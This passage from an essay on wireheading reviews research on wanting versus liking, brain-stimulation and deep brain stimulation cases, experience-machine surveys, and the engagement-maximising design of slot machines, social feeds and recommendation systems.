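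Pleasure seems to depend on a smaller and more fragile system than wanting does. Berridge's group found several "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. Opioids and the body's own cannabis-like chemicals can double or triple liking when they act on these hotspots, but dopamine can't. Stimulating one hotspot normally activates the others. If researchers suppress one while stimulating another, liking doesn't increase, although wanting still may. Designing a wire to give pleasure would therefore leave much less room for error than designing one to make people press a button.

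### Wanting and liking in people

From about 2000, other groups tested the distinction in people, who can rate wanting and liking separately. When researchers blocked dopamine with drugs or lowered it through diet, people wanted less food, cocaine or heroin, but they didn't rate these as less pleasurable. L-dopa, a drug that raises dopamine, didn't make ordinary people rate their pleasures higher. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave chocolate and vanilla milkshakes normal ratings for pleasure even when they had become apathetic about such pleasures.

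Some newer Parkinson's drugs act directly on dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or eating. Other patients crave L-dopa itself and visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions, though they don't necessarily like the drug more than patients who don't crave it.

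In the experiment closest to the question about the lever, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. So people can work for a drug without feeling pleasure from it or knowing that they prefer it.

Much of this evidence depends on people's ratings, and *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) warns that people aren't always good at observing their own emotional states. Berridge says the same, even though the ratings support his theory. The rat experiments are valuable partly because they gave a similar result without any ratings.

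But strong craving doesn't show that pleasure has disappeared. In a ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that people normally want things in proportion to how rewarding they are, and that exceptions mostly involve artificial interference with dopamine, as in cocaine addiction. This may limit what the theory that wanting and pleasure can separate explains about ordinary life. The objection is much less of a problem for wireheading, because a wire in the brain is artificial interference.

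Findings on music are harder to fit with the idea that dopamine produces wanting rather than pleasure. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* describes an experiment in which L-dopa strengthened people's responses to music and risperidone, which blocks dopamine, weakened them. The review concludes that dopamine helps to cause musical pleasure. Risperidone also affects serotonin, though, so its effect may not be due to dopamine alone. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026) still links dopamine to wanting, and cites recent evidence that opioid receptors are prominent in the response to pleasurable music. Robinson and Berridge think there is now a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is wanting. That seems right as a summary of the field, but it leaves open whether dopamine sometimes adds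 a little pleasure.

### Rereading the electrode cases

Berridge thinks the old electrodes "may actually not have caused much pleasure". His main evidence is that in the 1960s, when researchers gave rats the current without making them do anything for it, the rats suddenly began eating, drinking, mating or caring for young. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes felt sudden urges for sex or drink. The current increased appetites, although psychologists had expected a rewarding current to reduce them, as a meal does. On Berridge's account, the current made whatever was available seem worth pursuing, including another burst of current.

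Kringelbach, who has often written with Berridge, shares this reading. He, Rømer Thomsen and Whybrow also suggest that brain stimulation may be one of the few rewards that leave people feeling little or no fullness afterwards. Heath's patient with narcolepsy, who kept building up to something he never reached, fits this description well.

Evidence also suggests that each burst of current creates the urge for the next. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, describe thirsty rats choosing between water and brain stimulation in a T-shaped maze. The rats chose stimulation if they had just received some for free, but chose water after a long delay. This may be why Olds and Milner's first rat needed a free shock before it would start pressing again, though it can't explain why later rats ran to the pedal at the start of each day.

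Berridge's lip-licking test shows that the current didn't make sugar taste better, but a rat might still have enjoyed the current itself. A person can enjoy a hot bath without enjoying a sandwich any more than usual. Nobody has found a facial expression that would show whether the rats enjoyed the current.

The electrodes may not have worked mainly through dopamine, either. Dopamine fibres are thin and hard to excite with brief electrical pulses, so the current mostly excites thicker fibres nearby. Researchers long assumed that these fibres then excited the dopamine cells. Shizgal's group tested this by giving a drug that keeps dopamine active for longer to rats that had to hold down a lever to earn stimulation. The drug made weaker stimulation more effective in rats whose dopamine cells the researchers stimulated directly with light. It didn't do so in rats with electrodes, though it did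 change how much time they would give up for the reward. If the electrical reward had to pass through the dopamine cells, the drug should have made weaker stimulation more effective in both groups.

Pallikaras and Shizgal conclude that two routes lead to reward-seeking, only one of which runs through dopamine. Their model doesn't cover how either route feels, but it weakens the inference from "dopamine isn't pleasure" to "the rats felt no pleasure".

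The strongest evidence that the stimulation gave more than craving is what people said about it. B-19 reported pleasure, as did some patients of the Norwegian researcher Carl Sem-Jacobsen. According to Delgado's summary of Sem-Jacobsen's results, patients laughed and wanted more when stimulated at eight of 643 contacts. In 2004 the neurologist Michael Okun and colleagues described a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who smiled on one side of the face and felt euphoric when they tested an electrode near the nucleus accumbens. A smile alone would be weak evidence of pleasure, because the current may move the facial muscles directly. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* discusses using stimulation-induced smiles to choose settings. It notes a similar difficulty and adds that about two-thirds of contacts have no noticeable effect on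 mood or smiling.

*Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two people who felt euphoria when doctors stimulated the amygdala. One laughed and said he "could do this all day" as he pictured himself floating over familiar scenery. At another point he saw green pasture, called it beautiful and repeatedly wished he could be there. He almost certainly felt both pleasure and longing. The other man felt some euphoria and said he was "practically normal", which sounds at least partly like relief.

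So electrodes can produce pleasure at some sites, and much of the pressing at other sites may have come from craving. If the rats mostly craved the current, a hedonist can agree that they were badly off, because they got little pleasure. Neither critics nor enthusiasts could then use the rats to show what a life of pure pleasure is like or that one is possible.

Whether the stimulation gave pleasure or craving, compulsive pressing is not evidence that people endorsed the life that went with it. Someone driven by craving may press for something they don't enjoy. Pleasure would be a better reason to press, but they could still think the habit was ruining them, as the woman with the pain implant apparently did. The way to find out whether people endorse a level of stimulation is to ask them, preferably between surges.

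### The man who wanted to be a little happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and an anxiety disorder. Doctors had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens a few years earlier, and the treatment had worked fairly well. When the stimulator's battery needed changing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10.

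| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety | How he felt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About 2 | 8 | Little effect |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Somewhat better |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal | The setting they agreed on |
| 4 | 10 | None | "Like being high on drugs" |
| 5 | Ecstatic, almost out of control | 7 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" |

At 4 volts the patient's gloomy expression changed to a huge smile. They settled on 3 volts, which seemed a reasonable compromise and wouldn't drain the $5,000 battery too quickly. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead.

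Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to move in both directions and for good events to feel good. The patient gave in and agreed to regular check-ups, but he soon stopped coming and the doctors lost track of him. Pearce would accept most of Synofzik's reasoning, but would ask why the whole range of moods couldn't be higher.

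His request is better evidence of acceptance than thousands of presses, because he had tried the higher settings, waited overnight, and asked while his mood was close to normal. He also didn't want as much as possible, since he had found 5 volts too much. But his anxiety disappeared at the same setting where his happiness reached 10, so he may have wanted relief as much as pleasure. Remembering how 4 volts felt could also have made him crave it, even after a night's sleep.

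In a 2012 article, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors have no duty to raise stimulation above a therapeutic level just because a patient asks, as patients don't choose the settings of their pacemakers either. Frank points out that the comparison is weak, because few people understand heart rhythms but everyone knows something about their own mood. Synofzik and his colleagues did not think that using stimulation to make people happier was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown that people would benefit and that it was expensive, at 20,000 dollars for the device and another 50,000 to 100,000 for the operation and hospital care.

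The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys and his team implanted electrodes in a young woman with OCD and found settings that made her very happy but did not change her compulsions. She asked him to leave the device alone because she finally felt well. Denys told a newspaper that he switched it off because his job was to treat her complaints, not to make her happy.

Denys had a practical reason to keep trying other settings, since one might have relieved the compulsions. But if none did, his reason for switching off the stimulation would be hard to defend to her, because she would have the same illness and feel worse. A critic of hedonism could rightly answer that feeling well didn't give her back the work or friendships that people can lose to compulsions, though switching off the stimulation didn't either.

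Stimulation can also make people pursue things in the world around them. Berridge describes another German patient with an accumbens electrode, who remarked when it first came on that he was in Cologne and had never visited the cathedral. He went the next day. A woman with an electrode in another region talked without stopping, said she was in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. In both cases the current seems to have increased wanting, which the patients directed at whatever was nearby.

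### Removing distress or adding pleasure

Doctors who treat depression with electrodes disagree about whether to stimulate reward pathways. The neurologist Helen Mayberg thinks severe depression is an active process that causes psychological pain, and that treatment should stop the process. She targeted area 25, a small part of the cortex that becomes active when people think of something sad.

Her first patient, a former nurse, had an operation in Toronto in 2003. At the lowest contact on the electrode, even 9 volts had no effect. When the team stimulated half a millimetre higher at 6 volts, she asked whether they were doing something. She felt a sudden great calm, which she compared to going out after a long winter and seeing the first shoots. The calm vanished when they turned off the current.

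Mayberg told Frank that she brings patients from minus 10 to 0, and that the rest is up to them. One woman with a history of alcohol problems went home and waited for her electrodes to make her feel drunk or euphoric, and Mayberg had to explain that they wouldn't. She thinks doctors who stimulate the reward system will end up with patients who "demand more and more current".

The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, thinks the central problem in depression is anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. He learned this from a professor who told him to ask depressed patients what gave them pleasure, because they would answer "nothing". With the surgeon Volker Coenen, he stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, the same pathway that Olds's rats kept pressing a lever to stimulate. He told Frank that his patients hadn't become hypomanic, and that too much current at worst made them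 tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee.

Their later trial, *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression* (Coenen, Bewernick and colleagues, 2019), mostly supports him on that. They treated 16 people whose depression had resisted other treatments, and saw no euphoria when they looked for it during surgery and afterwards. One patient became hypomanic for three days after a change of settings, and recovered when the doctors changed them again. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports similar episodes in patients with implants for OCD, and adjusting the settings ended those too.

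It is less certain whether the current treated the depression. Coenen and colleagues left it off in one group for the first eight weeks without telling the patients or the people rating them. Both groups improved, with no clear difference between them. With everyone on stimulation, average scores over a year fell from 29.6 to 12.9 on a standard depression scale, and half the patients were in remission at the end. By then there was no untreated group for comparison, and 14 of the 16 patients had also changed their medication.

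The distinction between wanting and liking complicates Schlaepfer's account. Pallikaras and Shizgal point out that depressed people rate sugar solutions about as highly as other people do, but are less willing to work for rewards. A patient who says that nothing gives them pleasure may mean that nothing seems worth pursuing. Stimulating the reward pathway might then restore their motivation without adding pleasure, which would explain why Coenen's patients got better without feeling high. But dopamine can't be the whole explanation, because stimulant drugs that raise it lift mood only briefly and have mostly failed as treatments for depression.

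*Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) says that no regulator has approved either approach, although about half of 275 patients in one meta-analysis had responded in the long term. The first large trial of Mayberg's target failed. In a later 24-week study, 90% of patients responded, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026). Targets in and near the reward system have also done reasonably well. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (2025) reports that half of 26 patients responded once everyone knew the current was on. A larger trial of Schlaepfer's target, FORESEE III, has promising interim results, according to *From lobotomy to connectomics* (2026).

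Synofzik's patient is one clear example of the demands for more current that Mayberg warned about, but Coenen and colleagues don't report a series of similar demands. The method of delivery may matter. Olds's rats got a short burst each time they pressed a lever, while Coenen's patients got steady stimulation whatever they did, at a strength chosen by doctors, so they had no reason to keep pressing.

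### Choosing one's own level

People with spinal implants for pain have more control. *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations*, a manufacturer's account of spinal cord stimulation, describes a small handheld programmer that lets patients adjust the current within limits set by their doctor. Nobody seems to have published a record of what level people with mood implants choose after six months and whether they keep raising it. Such a record would test Taylor's adjustable implant much better than anything from Tulane. Frank expects that once stimulation becomes a standard treatment, patients who want a higher setting will find a doctor who agrees.

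Some meditators say they can produce intense pleasure without a device. Buddhist practitioners describe states of deep absorption called jhanas, the early ones full of joy. For *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013), Michael Hagerty and colleagues recorded the brain activity of one highly experienced practitioner as he entered these states. He reported extreme joy, and activity rose in his nucleus accumbens, among other regions. The researchers described this as stimulating one's own reward system by thought alone.

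If he was right about how he felt, he could have intense pleasure whenever he liked, without surgery or anyone else controlling the supply. But he was a single volunteer with years of training, and the scan can't confirm that he felt pleasure, because the accumbens takes part in wanting as well as liking. People who practise for years have also chosen that life and kept to it, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone could get the same feeling by pressing a button.

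## What people choose when surveys offer them a machine or a pill

Nobody has offered healthy people a working wire or experience machine, so the closest evidence of what they would choose comes from surveys that describe one. Nozick predicted that most people would refuse his machine, but he never tested this. Philosophers have since tested it many times, and the answers have varied widely with small changes to the description.

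### Nozick's own offer

In 2012, Dan Weijers surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios, made a choice and explained it. Weijers (2014) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 wording, or 84%, preferred reality to the machine. The philosophy and marketing students didn't differ significantly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter description in 2018, and 71% of their participants refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

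Nozick was therefore right about his own version. But Weijers found that 34% of the students who refused showed imaginative resistance, which means they rejected part of the story they were supposed to take for granted. Some worried that the machine would break down, for example, although Nozick's machine works perfectly. Another 10% showed what Weijers called overactive imagination, adding features that Nozick never mentioned.

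Weijers counted answers such as "the machine seems scary or unnatural" in the second group. According to the encyclopedia, this is unfair because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. Even if we excluded every answer Weijers faulted, about 37 refusals would remain against 13 acceptances. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining students would still have refused, so misreading the story can't by itself explain the majority.

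In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the rules of a thought experiment better than laypeople. He found the two kinds of imaginative failure in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. The philosophers also answered inconsistently across different versions of the machine, and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople.

### Waking up in the machine

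In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question by asking whether people already in an experience machine would get out. Someone who refuses to enter because reality matters more than pleasure should also want to leave.

Felipe De Brigard gave a version of this choice to American undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In his story, a man tells the reader that their whole life has been a computer program. *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the passage in which he explains that a company connected the wrong person and would like to apologise. The reader can go back to real life or stay connected, in which case the company will erase their memory of the conversation.

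De Brigard gave different students different information about the life waiting outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

| Real life outside the machine | Chose to leave | Chose to stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information | 54% | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Writers often quote the 13% as though it were the result for the reversed machine in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it this way without mentioning the prison. But we can learn little about how much someone values reality from their wish to stay out of prison.

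The Monaco result is stranger because half the students stayed, even though someone who cares about reality should leave, and so should a hedonist who thinks a rich artist's life would be more pleasant. De Brigard concluded that the students who stayed valued the life they already had, whether or not it was virtual.

Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 72%. De Brigard also didn't give his students Nozick's original question, so we can only compare his results with Weijers's 84%. That comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from reversing the question, because the two researchers surveyed different students under different conditions.

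### The pull of the life one has

Status quo bias also affects much more ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. Only about 10% did. In another study, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers had expensive, reliable service and others had cheaper, less reliable service. About 60% in each group preferred what they already had, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

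A common explanation is that people give a loss about twice as much weight as a gain of the same size. Suppose, for example, that a woman thinks the machine would add 15 units of pleasure to her life. If she is outside it, connecting means losing contact with reality, and she counts that loss double, so she will refuse as long as reality is worth more than 7.5 units to her. If she is already inside, leaving means losing the 15 units, which count as 30, so she will stay unless reality is worth more than 30.

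Anyone who values reality at between 7.5 and 30 units will therefore stay where they are in both cases. That range runs from people who care about reality half as much as the extra pleasure to people who care nearly twice as much. If status quo bias works like this, refusing to enter the machine is weak evidence that someone values reality more than pleasure, and staying in it is equally weak evidence that they don't.

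It may also be unfair to call the preference a bias. Weijers himself attributes some of it to caution about an unfamiliar life, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions risk aversion. The swap is permanent, and the person has only someone else's word for what the new life is like, so they could refuse out of caution rather than an irrational attachment to the present.

Basil Smith offered another explanation in 2011, that De Brigard's students may have chosen to stay because they would lose their friends and families by leaving. A man who stays in the machine to be with his wife has a reason beyond preferring what is familiar, even if he has just learned that she is part of a program.

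De Brigard's follow-up fits either explanation. When he added that life outside was nothing like the life the students knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine. Smith tested a similar version on a more varied sample from two countries, stressing that anyone who left would have to start a new life, and 71% chose to stay. Smith also tried removing the loss of their old life by having the machine's owners recreate everything and everyone outside exactly as before. Weijers objects that this brings back the freebie problem, because people who leave get reality without giving anything up.

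The same difficulty affects a scenario that Weijers wrote. A philosopher learns at a conference that their life so far has been a simulation, and visits reality before deciding whether to stay there. Reality is a little duller, most friends from the simulation either don't exist or are in machines of their own, and the philosopher's real father is a stranger. Weijers says that dramatically more people choose the machine in this version, but it changes the relationships and the quality of life as well as the status quo.

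### Choosing for Boris

Weijers's 2012 survey included a more careful attempt to remove the influence of the status quo. In its scenario, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching regularly without noticing. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Neither option is the status quo for him, and readers have no personal stake in the answer. Rowland later reused the character.

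Weijers also rewrote the description of the machine. He told readers that they had tried one themselves and that it had given them an unpredictable series of remarkable experiences, including some struggle and grief. He asked them to assume that the machine always worked, ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, and say what was best for Boris himself.

About 80 students read this version, and 54.5% chose the machine. In a talk titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) showed how much each change had contributed.

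| Change | Increase in acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| Rewriting the description to remove distractions | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Giving the stranger half a life in each place | 12 points |

The increases add up to 40 points, slightly more than the 38-point gap between the published percentages. The largest increase came from the rewriting, before Boris appeared, so status quo bias isn't the only reason people refuse Nozick's machine.

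The 55% is often described as a majority for pleasure, but is safer to treat as an even split, because with so few students the true figure could easily be anywhere from 44% to 65%. In a 2011 run, 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for Boris. Weijers had told those students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in 2012 he said that it only felt that way. Losing real autonomy may have put a few students off, though the drop from 60% to 55% could also be chance.

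The last 12 points have a simpler explanation than status quo bias. Weijers told readers that nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. Readers could imagine an ordinary life for the stranger when he had no such history, but Boris seems miserable in reality, so even someone who valued reality highly might advise him to leave it.

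The 12-point effect of choosing for a stranger is also ambiguous. People may think more clearly when their own lives aren't involved, or they may care mainly about a stranger's comfort and less about whether his achievements are real. Löhr notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it for good, which fits both explanations.

### When the machine offers no extra pleasure

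In Rowland's version, where both lives were equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant, so at most one preferred the illusion for its own sake.

Rowland has another reply to the complaint that people couldn't call the two lives equal. Anyone who thought they were equal would have had to guess, and guesses should have split about evenly between the boxes. Only eight people ticked the machine, so few people can have been guessing. But the freebie problem remains, because people who thought that reality probably made no difference would still have had a reason to tick the real life.

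Rowland's result is still useful alongside Weijers's. Only 10% chose the machine when it offered no extra pleasure, while about 55% chose it when it offered a lot. Many people seem to prefer reality when the machine offers no extra pleasure, but to give reality up for enough of it. Rowland finds the same pattern in De Brigard's results, since far more students chose the machine over prison than over Monaco. But a hedonist would predict that difference too, and neither hedonism nor Rowland's view explains why half of the students turned Monaco down.

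### When everyone else has gone in

Weijers later tested Smith's point about relationships directly. He recruited American adults online, paid them a living wage and checked that they were attentive. They read a scenario set in 2062 in which they were offered a permanent place in an experience machine. They would be alone there except for simulated people, some of them improved versions of their friends. Of the 140 participants, 42% said accepting would be best for themselves.

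This is far above the 16% who accepted Nozick's machine in 2012. Weijers's version also included a promise of freedom from illness and disability, a large benefit for anyone who has either, though he calls it a clean test of Nozick's question. The samples differed too, so the wording may not explain the whole increase.

Another 101 people read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. Participants would never see them again, whichever option they chose, though the machine would supply enhanced copies. Acceptance rose to 68%.

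When reality no longer included people's existing relationships, the share who stayed out fell from 58% to 32%. Weijers concluded that losing those relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but he counted how many people changed their answer, not how much any of them valued reality. A hedonist would also have good reason to leave a world without anyone they love, because it would be lonely. Still, the result supports Smith's view that some of what looks like attachment to reality in these surveys is attachment to particular people.

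It also suggests that refusals may be less stable than they look, because each person who enters leaves someone else with less reason to stay out. A rough calculation assumes that acceptance rises in a straight line from 42%, when none of a person's family and friends have entered, to 68%, when all of them have. If 42% of people enter first, those who remain will on average have seen 42% of their family and friends go in, and the share willing to enter rises to about 53%. Repeating the calculation brings the share to about 57%, where it settles, so on these assumptions a minority would become a majority without any improvement in the machine.

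Weijers also found that, in the first group, people who were interested in virtual reality or had often felt depressed in the past week were more likely to choose the machine. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in virtual reality, the odds of staying out were about 37% lower. He warned that this was "fishing", because he had tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. He found neither link in the second group, where people with more supportive relationships were slightly more likely to enter, perhaps because the machine offered a way to regain what they had just lost.

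The link with depression would make sense if it held up in a larger study. A miserable person gives up less by leaving an ordinary life, and Heath's patient B-19 and the German man with the adjustable stimulator were both in distress.

### Pills instead of tanks

Hindriks and Douven suspected that people were reacting to the tank and the electrodes, so they also offered an experience pill. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill.

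Swallowing a pill is familiar and less alarming than floating in a tank. The pill also changes how a person feels without changing what they perceive, so someone who takes it still has a real job and real friends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people considering the pill are choosing between pleasure and feelings that suit their circumstances, and that we shouldn't compare their answers with answers about the machine.

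That is a fair objection if the aim is to test Nozick's argument. But we learn more about engineered pleasure in general from the pill, because it resembles a mood implant or the higher set-point that Pearce recommends. About half of those asked were willing to have pleasure they hadn't earned, as long as they could go on living their own lives.

Far more people (89%) would take a third product, a pill that improves overall functioning. This suggests that people don't object to altering themselves with drugs as such. They are more willing to do it to become capable than to feel good.

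Healthy people were also more willing to take a drug to enhance traits they didn't consider fundamental to their identity, according to research by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin described in Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008). Someone who sees cheerfulness, but not concentration, as part of who they are might accept a pill for concentration and refuse one for cheerfulness. This could explain some of the gap between the two pills, though Hindriks and Douven's participants may have thought that better functioning would make them happier anyway.

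### Pure pleasure for everybody

Most of these surveys are about simulated lives. The closest to classic wireheading is *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021), a study at a Chinese university. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents said this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

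Inglis described a future in which everybody is connected, so that nobody would refuse out of duty to the people left behind. She took the result as evidence against hedonism. The encyclopedia replies that describing a future for everyone may make people think about morality more, because we expect moral rules to apply to everyone. People may also have imagined that constant pleasure would become boring, although Inglis had ruled this out, or been disgusted by the idea of a permanent heroin high.

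The question also differs from a personal offer. Someone might happily take a pleasure machine for themselves and still be appalled at connecting every person and animal on Earth, with nobody left to do anything else. Inglis's 5.3% is good evidence that very few people see universal wireheading as an ideal, but we can't infer much from it about how many would try wireheading themselves.

### What a refusal predicts

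Smith thinks no survey can settle the matter, because people filling in a form aren't in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Defenders of the surveys reply that this is an advantage, since a person who isn't frightened or tempted may judge more clearly whether a life in the machine would be good. That is a reasonable answer for philosophers testing hedonism. But Smith is right about predicting what people will do, because that requires knowing how they behave when they are frightened or tempted.

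The surveys support a fairly confident prediction that most adults with tolerable lives would refuse a permanent place in a tank if it were offered tomorrow and their families were staying behind. They might refuse out of love for reality, attachment to their families, caution or distrust of the technology, but the prediction doesn't depend on which.

A company trying to sell engineered pleasure would have little reason to make that offer. It could let customers try the product for an evening and stop whenever they liked, which would remove most of the risk. It could sell a pill or a headset instead of a tank, and give families a discount for joining together. Each of these changes weakens a reason people gave for refusing or resembles a change that raised acceptance in a survey. De Brigard points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. Users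 can join it without committing to stay for life.

Therefore, even if someone sincerely refuses Nozick's machine, we learn little about whether they would accept a smaller offer, such as the experience pill.

None of these surveys asked parents to choose for a child. The nearest Weijers came was to replace Boris with a cousin or a friend, and he told readers of the friend version that they would never actually give the friend their opinion. A parent's decision, by contrast, takes effect. The parent has to live with the child afterwards, and the child may one day ask why they made it.

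## Whether heavy use of feeds, games and AI companions counts as acceptance

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that more than 5 billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average. By Lindsey's test, which looks at how people spend their time, they seem to have accepted a good deal of engineered reward already. But that test doesn't distinguish people who are glad to spend those two hours from people who keep meaning to stop or who would leave if their friends did too.

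### From slot machines to feeds

Casinos worked out much of the design before smartphones existed. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did field research in Las Vegas for fifteen years. Her book *Addiction by Design* (Princeton University Press) explains that slot machines and other electronic terminals had overtaken card tables and roulette wheels as the gambling industry's main source of revenue. One gambler, a hotel worker named Mollie, spent whole paychecks on two-day video poker binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. She told Schüll that she wasn't playing to win, and MIT News quotes her as wanting to "stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters".

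Schüll's *Gambled Away* describes another player, Patsy, who discovered video poker on trips to the grocery store. Her husband gave her money for food and milk, and she lost it within twenty minutes at the machines on the way in. Ten years later she was playing before work, at lunch, on all her breaks and after work. She talked about disappearing into the screen, which sounds more like relief than pleasure.

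Designers help players stay in the zone by removing interruptions. 99% Invisible reports that they removed the levers from slot machines for this reason. Casinos also avoid right-angle turns in their corridors because, Schüll says, a sharp turn makes people stop and think about what they are doing.

Unpredictable rewards also make it harder to stop. Suppose a machine pays a dollar on every tenth spin. A gambler soon learns that the nine spins after a payout pay nothing, so each payout is a good moment to leave. If every spin has a one-in-ten chance of paying a dollar, the average payout is still ten cents a spin, but no spin is a worse bet than the one before. Long losing runs are also normal, so the gambler can't take one as a sign that the rewards have ended.

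Many video games use the same principle when they sell boxes of random prizes. Feeds use it without charging money, since most posts are dull but the next one might be very funny or bring news from an old friend.

Feeds also lack the stopping points of older media. People who reach the last page of a newspaper or the closing credits of a television episode have to decide what to do next. Infinite scroll keeps adding posts and autoplay starts the next video, so people can continue without deciding to. Games can also discourage stopping by rewarding streaks of daily visits, which end if the player misses a day.

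Allcott and colleagues point out that platforms continuously refine their products through A/B testing. A company shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that performs better. If the company measures performance by time spent, it can end up with an addictive product without anyone intending to build one.

### How a feed can choose what its user likes least

A recommendation system is a program that decides which item a user sees next. In a simple version, engineers train it on records of what people watched and for how long, until it can predict how many minutes each item will add to a visit. It then shows the item it predicts will add the most.

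Suppose a man with a dripping tap opens a video app at ten in the evening, and the app chooses which of three videos to show him.

| Video | Chance he starts it | Minutes he stays if he does | Expected minutes | His rating next morning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to fix a dripping tap | 90% | 10 | 9 | 9 out of 10 |
| A friend's band | 80% | 5 | 4 | 8 out of 10 |
| Strangers arguing, in twelve parts | 50% | 40 | 20 | 3 out of 10 |

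The system shows him the argument, which he would have ranked last. It passes over the repair video partly because the video is useful, and he closes the app once he knows how to fix the tap. A reward that satisfies people can end the visit, so a system that maximises minutes may favour rewards that leave people unsatisfied. If he watches all twelve parts, those 40 minutes also become training data, and the system will show him more arguments.

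The time people spend on videos often matches how they rate them, since people leave videos that bore them. A company could train its system on next-day ratings instead of time spent, but few users give ratings, while every visit provides data on time spent.

AI-generated video removes one limit on this process. A feed of human-made videos can only choose among existing clips. A system that generates video could make a clip for a single viewer, record when he stopped watching, and adjust the next one. AI companions already write every reply for one person.

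### What people would choose in advance

In a 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues tested whether people use social media more than they want to. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still spent 12 minutes a day less on these apps than people who had received no offer, which suggests part of their earlier use had been habit.

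Other participants could set a daily time limit for each app. The limit took effect the next day and blocked the app once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. That is only 20 cents a day, but someone who fully endorsed their own use would have no reason to pay anything to limit it.

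Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that participants would have used social media 48 minutes (31%) less per day without self-control problems. The excess varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

The same estimate implies that they would still have chosen to spend about 107 minutes a day on these apps. About 42% had said they didn't want to change their phone use at all. So most of the use passes this test of endorsement, although some of it isn't engineered reward, such as looking up train times in a web browser.

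The calculation gives more weight to people's plans than to their later decisions to break them. A critic could object that people make plans that are too strict, as they do on New Year's Day, and that the enjoyment they get from breaking a plan should count just as much. But the effect of the limits remained stable for the whole period, whereas most people don't keep their resolutions that consistently.

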